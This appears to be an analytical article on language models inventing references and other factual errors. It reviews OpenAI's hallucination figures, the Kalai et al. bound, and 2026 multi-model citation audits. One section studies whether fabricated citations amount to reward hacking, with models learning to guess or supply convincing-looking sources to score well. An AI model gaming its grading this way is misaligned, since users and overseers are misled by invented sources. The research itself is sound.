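o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was twice o1's, even though o3 also got more answers right. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it produces more true ones and more false ones. It said that more research was needed to understand why. For o4-mini it had a simpler explanation, which is that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

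The numbers only partly support the explanation for o3. On PersonQA, o1's two rates add up to 63% and o3's to 92%. If the remaining questions are those the model did not answer, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Among the questions they answered, o1 was wrong 25% of the time (16/63) and o3 36% (33/92). Much of the doubling therefore came from o3 answering more questions, but its answers were also less reliable. OpenAI describes the two tests loosely, so the missing percentages could mean something other than unanswered questions. On SimpleQA, though, o3's two rates add up to exactly 100%, which would fit if it answered every question.

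It is also unclear how much the test covers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, noted that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI and that he could find no further details about it. He found the doubling interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. The system card doesn't say whether the models could browse the web during the tests, as both o3 and o4-mini can in ChatGPT. They probably had no web access, because a model that could look up the answers should get far more than 20% or 49% of short factual questions right.

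PersonQA tests recall of facts about people, which is similar to recall of references. Someone's birthplace is as arbitrary as a paper's page number, and a model can't deduce either. The result is a reason to suspect that o3 would invent references more readily than o1, especially since o3 answered so many more questions, but it doesn't show how many o3 would invent. Liu and colleagues later measured this directly for o4-mini and gpt-5-mini, in the legal documents they asked for.

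o3 also had a problem that counts of invented cases can't detect. In a study that LLRX describes, o3 sat law school exams and earned A+ grades, but in administrative law it applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after o3's training data ended. Search could have fixed this mistake, but more reasoning about the same training data could not.

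### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it said the model was significantly less likely to hallucinate than its predecessors. It supported this claim with tests run with and without web search.

For the first, OpenAI used anonymised prompts that represented what people ask ChatGPT, and let the models search. GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With thinking switched on, they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. OpenAI's chart for browsing-enabled traffic counts incorrect claims rather than responses with at least one error, and shows a reduction of about 65%. These figures all come from tests in which the models could look things up, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of a bibliography written from memory.

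The tests without search are more relevant here. OpenAI gave the models prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts and about objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, which asks for short biographies. Another language model, which could browse, checked the claims in each answer. OpenAI set reasoning effort to high for the reasoning models and reported about 80% fewer factual errors than o3.

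| Share of claims that were wrong, without search | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| FActScore | 6.7% | 23.5% | 38.7% | 2.8% |

GPT-5's error rates on the three tests were 81%, 82% and 88% lower than o3's, which supports the advertised comparison. But o3 was an unusually weak baseline. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5 on both parts of LongFact. GPT-5 clearly beat GPT-4.1 only on FActScore, with less than half the error rate. Most of the advertised reduction therefore reversed an increase in errors in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

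A news report in *Nature*, partly republished by Human Progress, compares the models on the people-and-places part of LongFact with and without browsing. GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong with browsing and 1.4% without it, while o3 got 5.1% and 7.9% wrong. GPT-4o, another model that doesn't reason, got 1.1% wrong without browsing, a lower rate than o3's with browsing. These figures differ a little from those in the table but show the same pattern.

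Differences as small as 1.0% versus 0.7% are weak evidence because the grader was a language model, and misjudging even one claim in 200 would account for much of the gap. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is too large to explain this way.

The measure is also limited because it covers only the claims a model makes. A model can lower its error rate by leaving out uncertain details or adding safe, well-known statements. Leaving out doubtful details is good behaviour in most settings, but someone who needs a reference for a particular sentence can't use a safe statement instead.

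### GPT-5's citations without internet access

The first published check of GPT-5's references found much worse results than OpenAI's own tests. For the *Nature* report, Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested GPT-5 on ScholarQA-CS, a set of open-ended computer science questions that require a short literature review. The scores depend partly on how well the citations support the statements in the answer.

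With web access, GPT-5 scored 55% for correctness, compared with 54% for human experts. OpenScholar, a system from Asai's institute that retrieves papers before it writes, scored 57%.

Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o did. Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, writes in a summary of the OpenScholar paper that GPT-4o fabricated at least 78% of its citations when researchers asked for recent literature in fields such as computer science and biomedicine. That is consistent with GPT-5's 39%, though the two figures may not come from exactly the same set of questions.

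The 39% "fabricated or muddled" figure combines papers that don't exist with real papers cited with the wrong details, so the share of wholly invented papers must be lower. Under the rules used by Topaz and colleagues or by Walters and Wilder, some of the muddled citations would have counted as real references with errors.

Asai knows the benchmark well, since she is first author on the OpenScholar paper, which also introduced ScholarQABench, the larger collection of tests. She also has an interest in the outcome, because the argument for OpenScholar is that models need to retrieve papers. Nature Asia (2026) lists a substantial reduction in citation hallucinations among the system's main benefits. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, particularly as the GPT-5 test was done for a news article. But her interest is not a reason to dismiss the result, since a biased test would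 probably not show GPT-5 making half as many errors as its predecessor.

The task was also hard. GPT-4o invented only 20% of its references in Linardon and colleagues' reviews of mental disorders, but it failed nearly four in five times on Asai's kind of question. This is probably in large part because new computer science papers appear quickly and reviews in the field tend to cite recent ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o when they restricted publication dates. So GPT-5's 39% does not show that it is worse than GPT-4, which invented 18% of its references for student essays.

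The errors may have halved because GPT-5 retained more papers, was trained on more recent ones, or was more likely to omit a citation. Its training in reasoning may also have contributed, but a comparison between two models that may differ in all these ways can't isolate that effect.

### Error rates per claim and per reference

Without search, GPT-5 got about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact and 39% of citations wrong on ScholarQA-CS.

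This is partly because a long answer contains many claims and few references. For example, an answer might have 200 checkable claims, ten of which are references. If four of the references are invented and everything else is true, 40% of the references are wrong but only 2% of the claims are. A developer could accurately report the 2% figure even though a student who copied the bibliography would have four invented references. LongFact's prompts don't ask for a bibliography, so references are mostly absent from the test.

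A reference also combines several facts, and one mistake is enough to make it wrong. Suppose a model gets each of six parts (title, authors, year, journal, volume and pages) wrong 1.4% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one part is wrong is then 1 − 0.986⁶, or about 8%, well below 39%. To reach 39% this way, the model would have to get each part wrong about 8% of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent, because when a model invents a paper, most of the details are wrong together.

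The details in a reference must also be harder to recall than the average claim. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears in thousands of documents in many different wordings, so a model that retains one of them poorly can rely on the rest. The volume and page numbers of a little-cited paper may appear in only a handful of places, always as the same string of digits. GPT-5's error rate on FActScore, which includes biographies of obscure people, was more than twice its rate on LongFact. This gives a hint of how much harder rarely mentioned facts are to recall, although neither test asked for references.

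Error rates on claims and on citations can move in opposite directions. On LongFact without browsing, GPT-5 got slightly more claims wrong than GPT-4o, 1.4% against 1.1%, but on citations without internet access it made about half as many errors as GPT-4o. GPT-5's references were therefore better than a comparison of the two models' claims would suggest, but not as close to error-free as its 80% improvement over o3 might suggest.

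## Why a model without search invents references

The difficulty of recalling a volume or page number doesn't explain why a model writes a wrong reference instead of none. The best-known explanation comes from a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. In an example close to an invented reference, they asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. Kalai's real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

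### Easy format, hard content

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually from among the likeliest. Suppose the text so far is "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d". The training data contained a huge number of case citations, so the model gives nearly all the probability to numbers that could be a page. If it also learned this particular citation, most of the probability falls on 762. If it didn't, the probability is spread over hundreds of page numbers, and the software still picks one, which produces a citation that looks just like a correct one.

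Any reference in the training data helps a model learn the format, so it gets the format right almost every time. Other references help much less with the content. For example, knowing every other page number in the *Federal Reporter* doesn't help anyone find the page where a particular case starts. The year does limit the possible volumes, and a title has to suit its topic, so the references a model invents are plausible.

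*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 offered a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. The first two surnames belong to real researchers who have published together, the journal is real, and the title begins like that of a real paper. GPT-4.1 seems to have merged several real references into one.

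### A lower bound for pretrained models

Kalai and colleagues asked how many errors of this kind a model must make after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, and it produces a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

They start by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

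err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), |V| is the number of true statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the last two terms are tiny and the model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least 20% of its output must be false.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and so will write it fairly often. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still has to give its low-probability statements, taken together, as much probability as they have in real text. Most of these statements are false, so much of that probability goes to falsehoods.

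A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

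The second theorem applies this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

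where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and the 364 wrong dates for each birthday. A perfectly calibrated base model then has an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. With only a million examples the bound is much weaker, about 8%.

The bound depends on facts that appear once in the training data because their share of the examples is an estimate of how often new facts will appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples so far were facts that appeared only once, then roughly a fifth of future examples will be facts that haven't appeared at all. Those birthdays aren't in the training data, but the model has learned that text usually gives a date where a birthday belongs, so it outputs one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

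The theorem assumes that every question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the other answers. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the data. Real training data contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real base models to do worse than the bound.

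### Do references fit the theorem?

Kalai and Vempala, two of the theorem's authors, raised the most serious doubt in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they proved an earlier version. They argued that references are probably not singletons, because even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Except for very recent publications, they saw "no inherent statistical necessity" for models to invent titles. They suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store much more than article titles.

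If they are right, the bound explains little of the rates of invented references that Walters and Wilder measured, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the theorem doesn't require a much higher error rate. Limited capacity seems a better explanation for most invented references. A paper mentioned five times in the training data is not a singleton, but five mentions may be too few for a model to retain its volume and page numbers. Neither paper measures how many references are singletons, so this explanation is untested.

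The theorem also assumes that each question has one right answer. This holds for a question like what page a case begins on, but not for a request for any five papers on a subject, which has many right answers.

The theorem also doesn't prove that ChatGPT must invent references, because people use it after post-training, which can increase δ. In the birthday example, the bound would fall to zero if δ rose to 0.19. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, which is evidence that post-training can change a model's behaviour a lot.

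### What the grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that models would abstain more often if the tests that developers compete on were scored differently. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has 30% confidence in a reference. Giving it scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and the model should abstain.

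| Average score for answering | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% confident | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% confident | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% confident | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

A test makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t if it deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75, the penalty is three points (the paper's text gives two, which doesn't match its formula). Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They want the established tests to state a penalty in their instructions. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination would not be enough, because a model that guesses would still score higher on all the others.

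However, the argument is weaker for references than for exam questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* notes that guessing always raises the expected score on multiple-choice tests, where a random answer to a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. A wholly invented article has practically no chance of matching a real one, so if the grader checks, inventing it earns zero points, the same as abstaining. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards guessing at half-remembered references but neither rewards nor penalizes pure invention. It may still encourage invention if models learn to guess on exam questions and then do the same in bibliographies.

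Graders who don't check references are a bigger problem, because they reward an invented reference as much as a real one. Graders could easily skip this check in post-training, where people or other models often pick the better of two answers, because looking up every citation takes time.

### A test of the incentive argument

Vempala called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive argument on models whose developers publish the weights at several stages of training. The main experiment used 12 versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, from base models to finished chat models, and 900 questions about science, medicine and American case law. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third were about works Naboulsi had made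 up, so they had no right answer.

For the little-cited works, post-training raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 5% in the base models to 57% in the post-trained ones. Across all the questions, asking the post-trained models for at least two citations raised the share from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase.

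The base models cited something in only 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the finished models, but they were not more careful.

One would expect these results if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for little-cited works, where made-up details would be most rewarded. It did not, and with three more models added, the rise was slightly less steep for these works than for famous ones. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because the same results could come from a model that has simply learned to supply what the user asks for, and so gives citations whether or not it remembers any.

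The timing of the rise also favours obedience over rewards for convincing answers as the explanation. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns to imitate example answers and its own answers are not scored. Rewards for convincing answers can't have caused that part directly, although the examples may have come from other models trained with such rewards.

The lack of a difference between famous and little-cited works is also a problem for the memory explanation. If that explanation is right, models that begin to cite more should invent more references where they have less to recall.

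The measurements are rough. A language model with web access judged most of the citations, and in the more demanding of two checks, the pipeline's labels matched Naboulsi's own only about 72% of the time. Most of its errors were real citations labeled as fabricated, so the reported fabrication rates are probably too high. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the study did not include any of OpenAI's models.

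In a smaller experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a model contains the information it would need to abstain. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model while it processed its own citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from new questions, the classifier picked out the fabricated one 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's activations therefore differ between its invented and real references, and developers might be able to use that difference to train better abstention.

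### Are famous papers recalled more accurately?

If invented references come from weak memory, a model should reproduce famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, 100 references in all. He looked up each one in Google Scholar and gave it two points if everything was right, one if the paper was real but some details were wrong, and zero if it didn't exist. The published averages imply that 17 references were fully correct, 64 were partly wrong and 19 were invented.

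Papers above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 points, and those below it averaged 0.725. The comparison includes the 19 invented papers, which nobody can have cited, and they may account for most of the difference. If Niimi counted them as having zero citations, they all went into the lower group with a score of zero, and without them that group would average about 1.16.

The better evidence comes from the 81 real papers. Niimi used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers to measure how similar each generated reference was to the true one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). Above roughly 1,000 citations, similarity was close to the maximum of 1, and Niimi concluded that GPT-4.1 had memorised these references almost word for word.

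The word "almost" is needed because a wrong page number barely changes this kind of similarity score. At most 17 of the papers above the median, about a third, can have been fully correct. The study also covers only one model and one field, and citation counts are an indirect measure of how often a paper appears in training data. The prompt let GPT-4.1 leave uncertain fields blank but required five papers per topic, with no option to decline. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 reproduces the details of famous papers more accurately, but much weaker evidence that it invents fewer papers on well-known subjects.

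### A preference for famous papers

Models also cite famous papers more often. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which generated reference lists strongly favoured highly cited works and prestigious journals. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up how often other papers had cited the references that existed. The models' medians ranged from 359 to 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields.

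Naser's medians cover only references that turned out to be real, so they combine two effects. A model might choose famous papers, or it might attempt all kinds and get only the famous ones right. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited? (2026)* separates the two by giving models the candidate papers, so they didn't have to recall any. Every model still concentrated its citations on a small share of the papers and never cited some that had appeared dozens of times. Human experts who did the same task showed no comparable effect. Memory alone therefore can't explain the preference.

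A model can lower its fabrication rate by citing well-known papers. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano invented the smallest shares of their references, and their real references had the highest median citation counts, both above 1,000. These two models may have retained more of the literature than the others, or they may have cited only papers that every model retains. A specialist looking for the one relevant trial would notice the difference, though a student writing an introductory essay hardly would.

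### What the memory explanation predicts

A model should invent references more often on subjects it has seen less about, and GPT-4o's higher rates on the less studied mental disorders fit this. New papers should also be hard to cite correctly, since other texts have had little time to mention them. All ten models Naser tested invented a larger share of their references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Some of that difference may come from papers published after a model's training data ended, which the model can't have seen.

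When a model recalls only part of a reference, it is likely to be the part that other texts repeat most. Writers often cite a paper by its first author and year, while the other authors and the page numbers appear mainly in bibliographies. In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 cited a paper on a language model design called Mega. It gave the right title, year and first author, Ma, but three of the four coauthors it listed were wrong. Topaz and colleagues found the same pattern of correct first authors and invented coauthors in medical references.

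Longer reasoning should help only when the answer can be worked out. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The title of Kalai's dissertation can't be worked out this way. A reasoning model that never retained the title can at best recognize that its candidates are doubtful and decline to answer. More reasoning might therefore produce more abstentions but should produce few additional correct references. An experiment covered below tests this prediction by varying GPT-5.5's reasoning effort.

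## The 2026 audits of academic and medical references

Asai's 39% figure for GPT-5 came from one subject, with only GPT-4o for comparison. In 2026, several groups gave the same requests to ten or more models, which makes it easier to see how much the results depend on the model.

Topaz and colleagues covered the longest span of releases, from GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. In April and July 2026 they tested 26 models from eight developers on their 69 biomedical passages, each missing one reference. They used two wordings of the request, repeated each several times, and collected 24,518 usable responses. None of the models could search the web.

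### Twenty-six models without search

The models supplied a paper that doesn't seem to exist in 55.4% of responses, a real paper with a working identifier in 30.9%, and a real title without a working identifier in 12.0%. They declined in the other 1.7%. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Released | Fabricated | Partial match | Verifiable | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 2.9% | 34.8% | 52.1% |
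| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 13.0% | 7.8% | 76.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 14.5% | 9.4% | 75.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 18.5% | 3.5% | 77.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 33.6% | 15.2% | 51.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 40.2% | 10.6% | 49.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 50.6% | 14.8% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 71.4% | 17.7% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
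| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 78.6% | 15.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 89.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Ministral 3B | Dec 2025 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 55.4% average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and they included several small ones that few people would use to write a paper. When the researchers tested models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. For Meta, 2.2% of references from Llama 4 Scout were verifiable, and 36.5% from the larger Llama 4 Maverick. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. We would expect this pattern if limited capacity causes most invented references.

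The five models released in 2026 invented references in 35.3% of responses, while the published counts imply a rate of about 59% for the 21 older models. Rates varied widely among the newer models. Mistral Small produced a quarter of the group's responses and about half of those with invented references. Without it, the group's rate would be about 24%.

It may also be harder than average to find references for these passages, since 50 of the 69 were published with a suspected fabricated reference. If an earlier author's chatbot invented a reference for a passage, other models may struggle with it too. The researchers don't give separate rates for the 19 passages published with a real reference, so it's unclear how much this matters.

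For those 50 passages, the models apparently made up new papers rather than repeating the published fabrications. The titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the fabricated titles in print, and the identifiers almost never matched.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate largely because it often declined to answer, saying it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. Among the prompts it answered, its fabrication rate was 21.3%, slightly higher than the 18.6% for Opus 4.6, which almost never declined. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented something, that rate should have been much lower. Per 100 prompts, it gave about 8 fewer invented references than Opus 4.6 but 43 fewer verifiable ones.

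That is a poor trade-off for most users, though perhaps not for a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison is also rough, because Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses, the fewest of any model, and nobody knows what it would have written in the cases it declined.

### Real papers with invented coauthors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named a verifiable paper almost equally often, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses. But Sonnet 4.5 got the authors right for only 28.7% of those papers, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. As a result, Sonnet 4.5 gave a reference that was correct in every field in 19.9% of its responses, while Opus 4.6 did so in 54.6%, the highest rate of any model. GPT-5.5 was second at 48.1%, and 11 of the 26 models were below 10%.

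Nearly all the errors were in the author lists. Among the verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. The test didn't check volume or page numbers, so "correct in every field" is a looser standard than a journal editor would apply.

The scoring rule for authors may exaggerate the difference between the two Claude models. Topaz and colleagues required every listed name to match the real author in the same position, but gave full credit to a list cut short with "et al." A model that correctly names the first author and adds "et al." passes, while one that lists all eight authors and gets the sixth wrong fails. The researchers don't report how often each model abbreviated. A difference in how often they did so could explain some of the gap, but it would have to be very large to explain all 50 percentage points.

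The rule may also help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo got the authors right for 53.9% of its verifiable papers and the newer GPT-4o for only 29.8%. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo cited about half as many real papers as GPT-4o. If these were mostly famous, their authors would have been easier to recall.

Wrong coauthors are a less serious fault than an invented paper, because anyone who follows the DOI can copy the correct names. Sonnet 4.5 invented fewer papers than Opus 4.6, so it was slightly better for writers who always correct the names this way, but Opus 4.6 was far better for those who paste references straight into a manuscript.

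### Lists of computer science papers

The largest test by number of references covers computer science. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 papers in each of 40 fields and extracted 331,809 references. Their program searched for each title in DBLP, an index of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar and on the open web. It accepted a reference if the title was at least about 90% similar to a real one, even if the authors or identifier did not match. They hand-checked samples of 400 accepted and 400 rejected references and found no mistakes among the accepted and eight among the rejected.

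The models invented between 14.2% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 94.9% (Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B) of their references. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 21.8%, GPT-5 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.5%. Small models again had the worst results. One of these, ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B, invented 78.6%, which is not surprising because it was built to operate software by looking at the screen.

These figures combine two settings. Only half the requests were closed-book, and for the other half Xu and colleagues turned on web search and told the models to reason step by step. GPT-5 invented 42.5% of its references without search or the reasoning instruction, and 59.0% with both. For most models, the setting made almost no difference.

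It would be very odd if real searching made GPT-5 worse. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that in another test, which used research questions, Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7% when it could search. Xu and colleagues reached all their models through an intermediary service, and they caution that its settings may not give access to each developer's full search or reasoning system. The closed-book figures are therefore more informative, and their range is nearly the same, from 14.7% to 95.3%.

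Three models appear in both this study and the biomedical one, and they come in the same order in each.

| Fabricated, without search | Computer science lists | Biomedical passages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 50.6% |

However, DeepSeek-V3.1 looks four times as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro in one column and only slightly more reliable in the other. A model's rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another, even when neither task allows search.

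Within computer science, the rate of invented references varied almost as much by subject as by model. The average ranged from 28.8% for research on computation and language to 80.2% for digital libraries, where even Claude Sonnet 4 invented 97.2%. The rate varied even more by supposed publication date, from 27.6% for references the models dated to 2000 to 98.8% for those they dated to 2025. All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so very few papers from 2025 can have been in their training data.

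Xu and colleagues also measured how often a model repeated references when given the same request again. About half of the real references GPT-5 gave were titles it had already supplied, often famous papers, compared with 4% of its invented ones. This supports the idea that models produce real references from memory and make up the others afresh each time.

### Do reasoning models invent fewer references?

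Neither study was designed to answer this question, and both leave out o1, o3 and o4-mini. Topaz and colleagues did test other reasoning models, and their rates of invented references varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 invented 33.6% of its references, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models tested. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which also reason before they answer, invented 78.6% and 89.2%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first, invented 35.9% and 38.1%, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1.

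Size is a much better predictor. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than five times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss models were released for people to run on their own hardware, and gpt-oss-20b did about as badly as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, at 89.0%. If reasoning could make up for poor recall of papers, the gpt-oss models should have done much better.

Many of the other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, can answer with or without reasoning, and Topaz and colleagues don't say which setting they used. So readers can't divide the 26 models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and compare the averages.

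The computer science lists show the same pattern. Without search, GPT-5 invented nearly three times as large a share of its references as DeepSeek-V3.1 and twice as large a share as Claude Sonnet 4. In a smaller test on the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that Grok-4, a reasoning model, invented 50% of its references and GPT-5.3 invented 27%. The published risk ratios imply about 8% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from 2024. The oldest and simplest of the three models was therefore the most reliable, unless differences in access to search explain the result.

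HalluHard, a benchmark described by The Decoder, comes closest to directly comparing models with and without reasoning. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. DeepSeek Reasoner did no better on it than DeepSeek Chat. Reasoning did help other models, but more reasoning didn't always help further, because the models then wrote longer answers with more claims to get wrong. The overall results include both invented sources and real sources that don't support the answer, so they aren't fabrication rates.

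Being a reasoning model therefore predicts very little by itself. However, *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports a benefit from increasing reasoning effort within one model.

### Prompts that supply or forbid references

Naser asked ten models, without search, about structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. From one model generation to the next, the hallucination rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. All ten models were mid-sized or small, because Naser left out specialised reasoning models and the largest systems.

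But the rates don't measure only what the models recalled. When Naser asked for "recent and influential" papers, 74.1% of the references were hallucinated, and when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, 55.0% were. The rate over the whole dataset was only 41.7%, so the rest of the references must have been much more accurate. The appendix suggests why. In some prompts, Naser gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to pick the best five, so it could get the titles right by copying them.

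This matters most for GPT-5-mini. Based on Naser's totals, each model could have received about 600 such prompts, or about 3,000 references at five papers each. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, less than half as many as GPT-4o-mini, so it may have copied most of them. If so, its 11.4% could be low because it recalled few papers of its own. Its real references might also have high citation counts because many came from Naser's lists.

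Another problem is that the matching rule can label a real paper as a hallucination. Naser's program scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the words of the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. If a real paper has ten different words in its title and the model gives only the first five, with the right authors and year, the reference scores 60 × 0.5 + 20 + 20 = 70 and falls below the threshold.

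More than half of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated were probably real papers with a shortened or slightly altered title. Of the references he counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. He used GPT-4.1-mini to look up 75 references in that band on the web, and it identified 71 as real.

| Hallucination rate | Score below 80 counts | Score below 65 counts |
|---|---|---|
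| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Under the looser rule, the ten models' rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%. OpenAI's improvement shrinks from fourfold to less than twofold, and Anthropic's deterioration shrinks from eight percentage points to less than four. The supplied lists still affect both changes.

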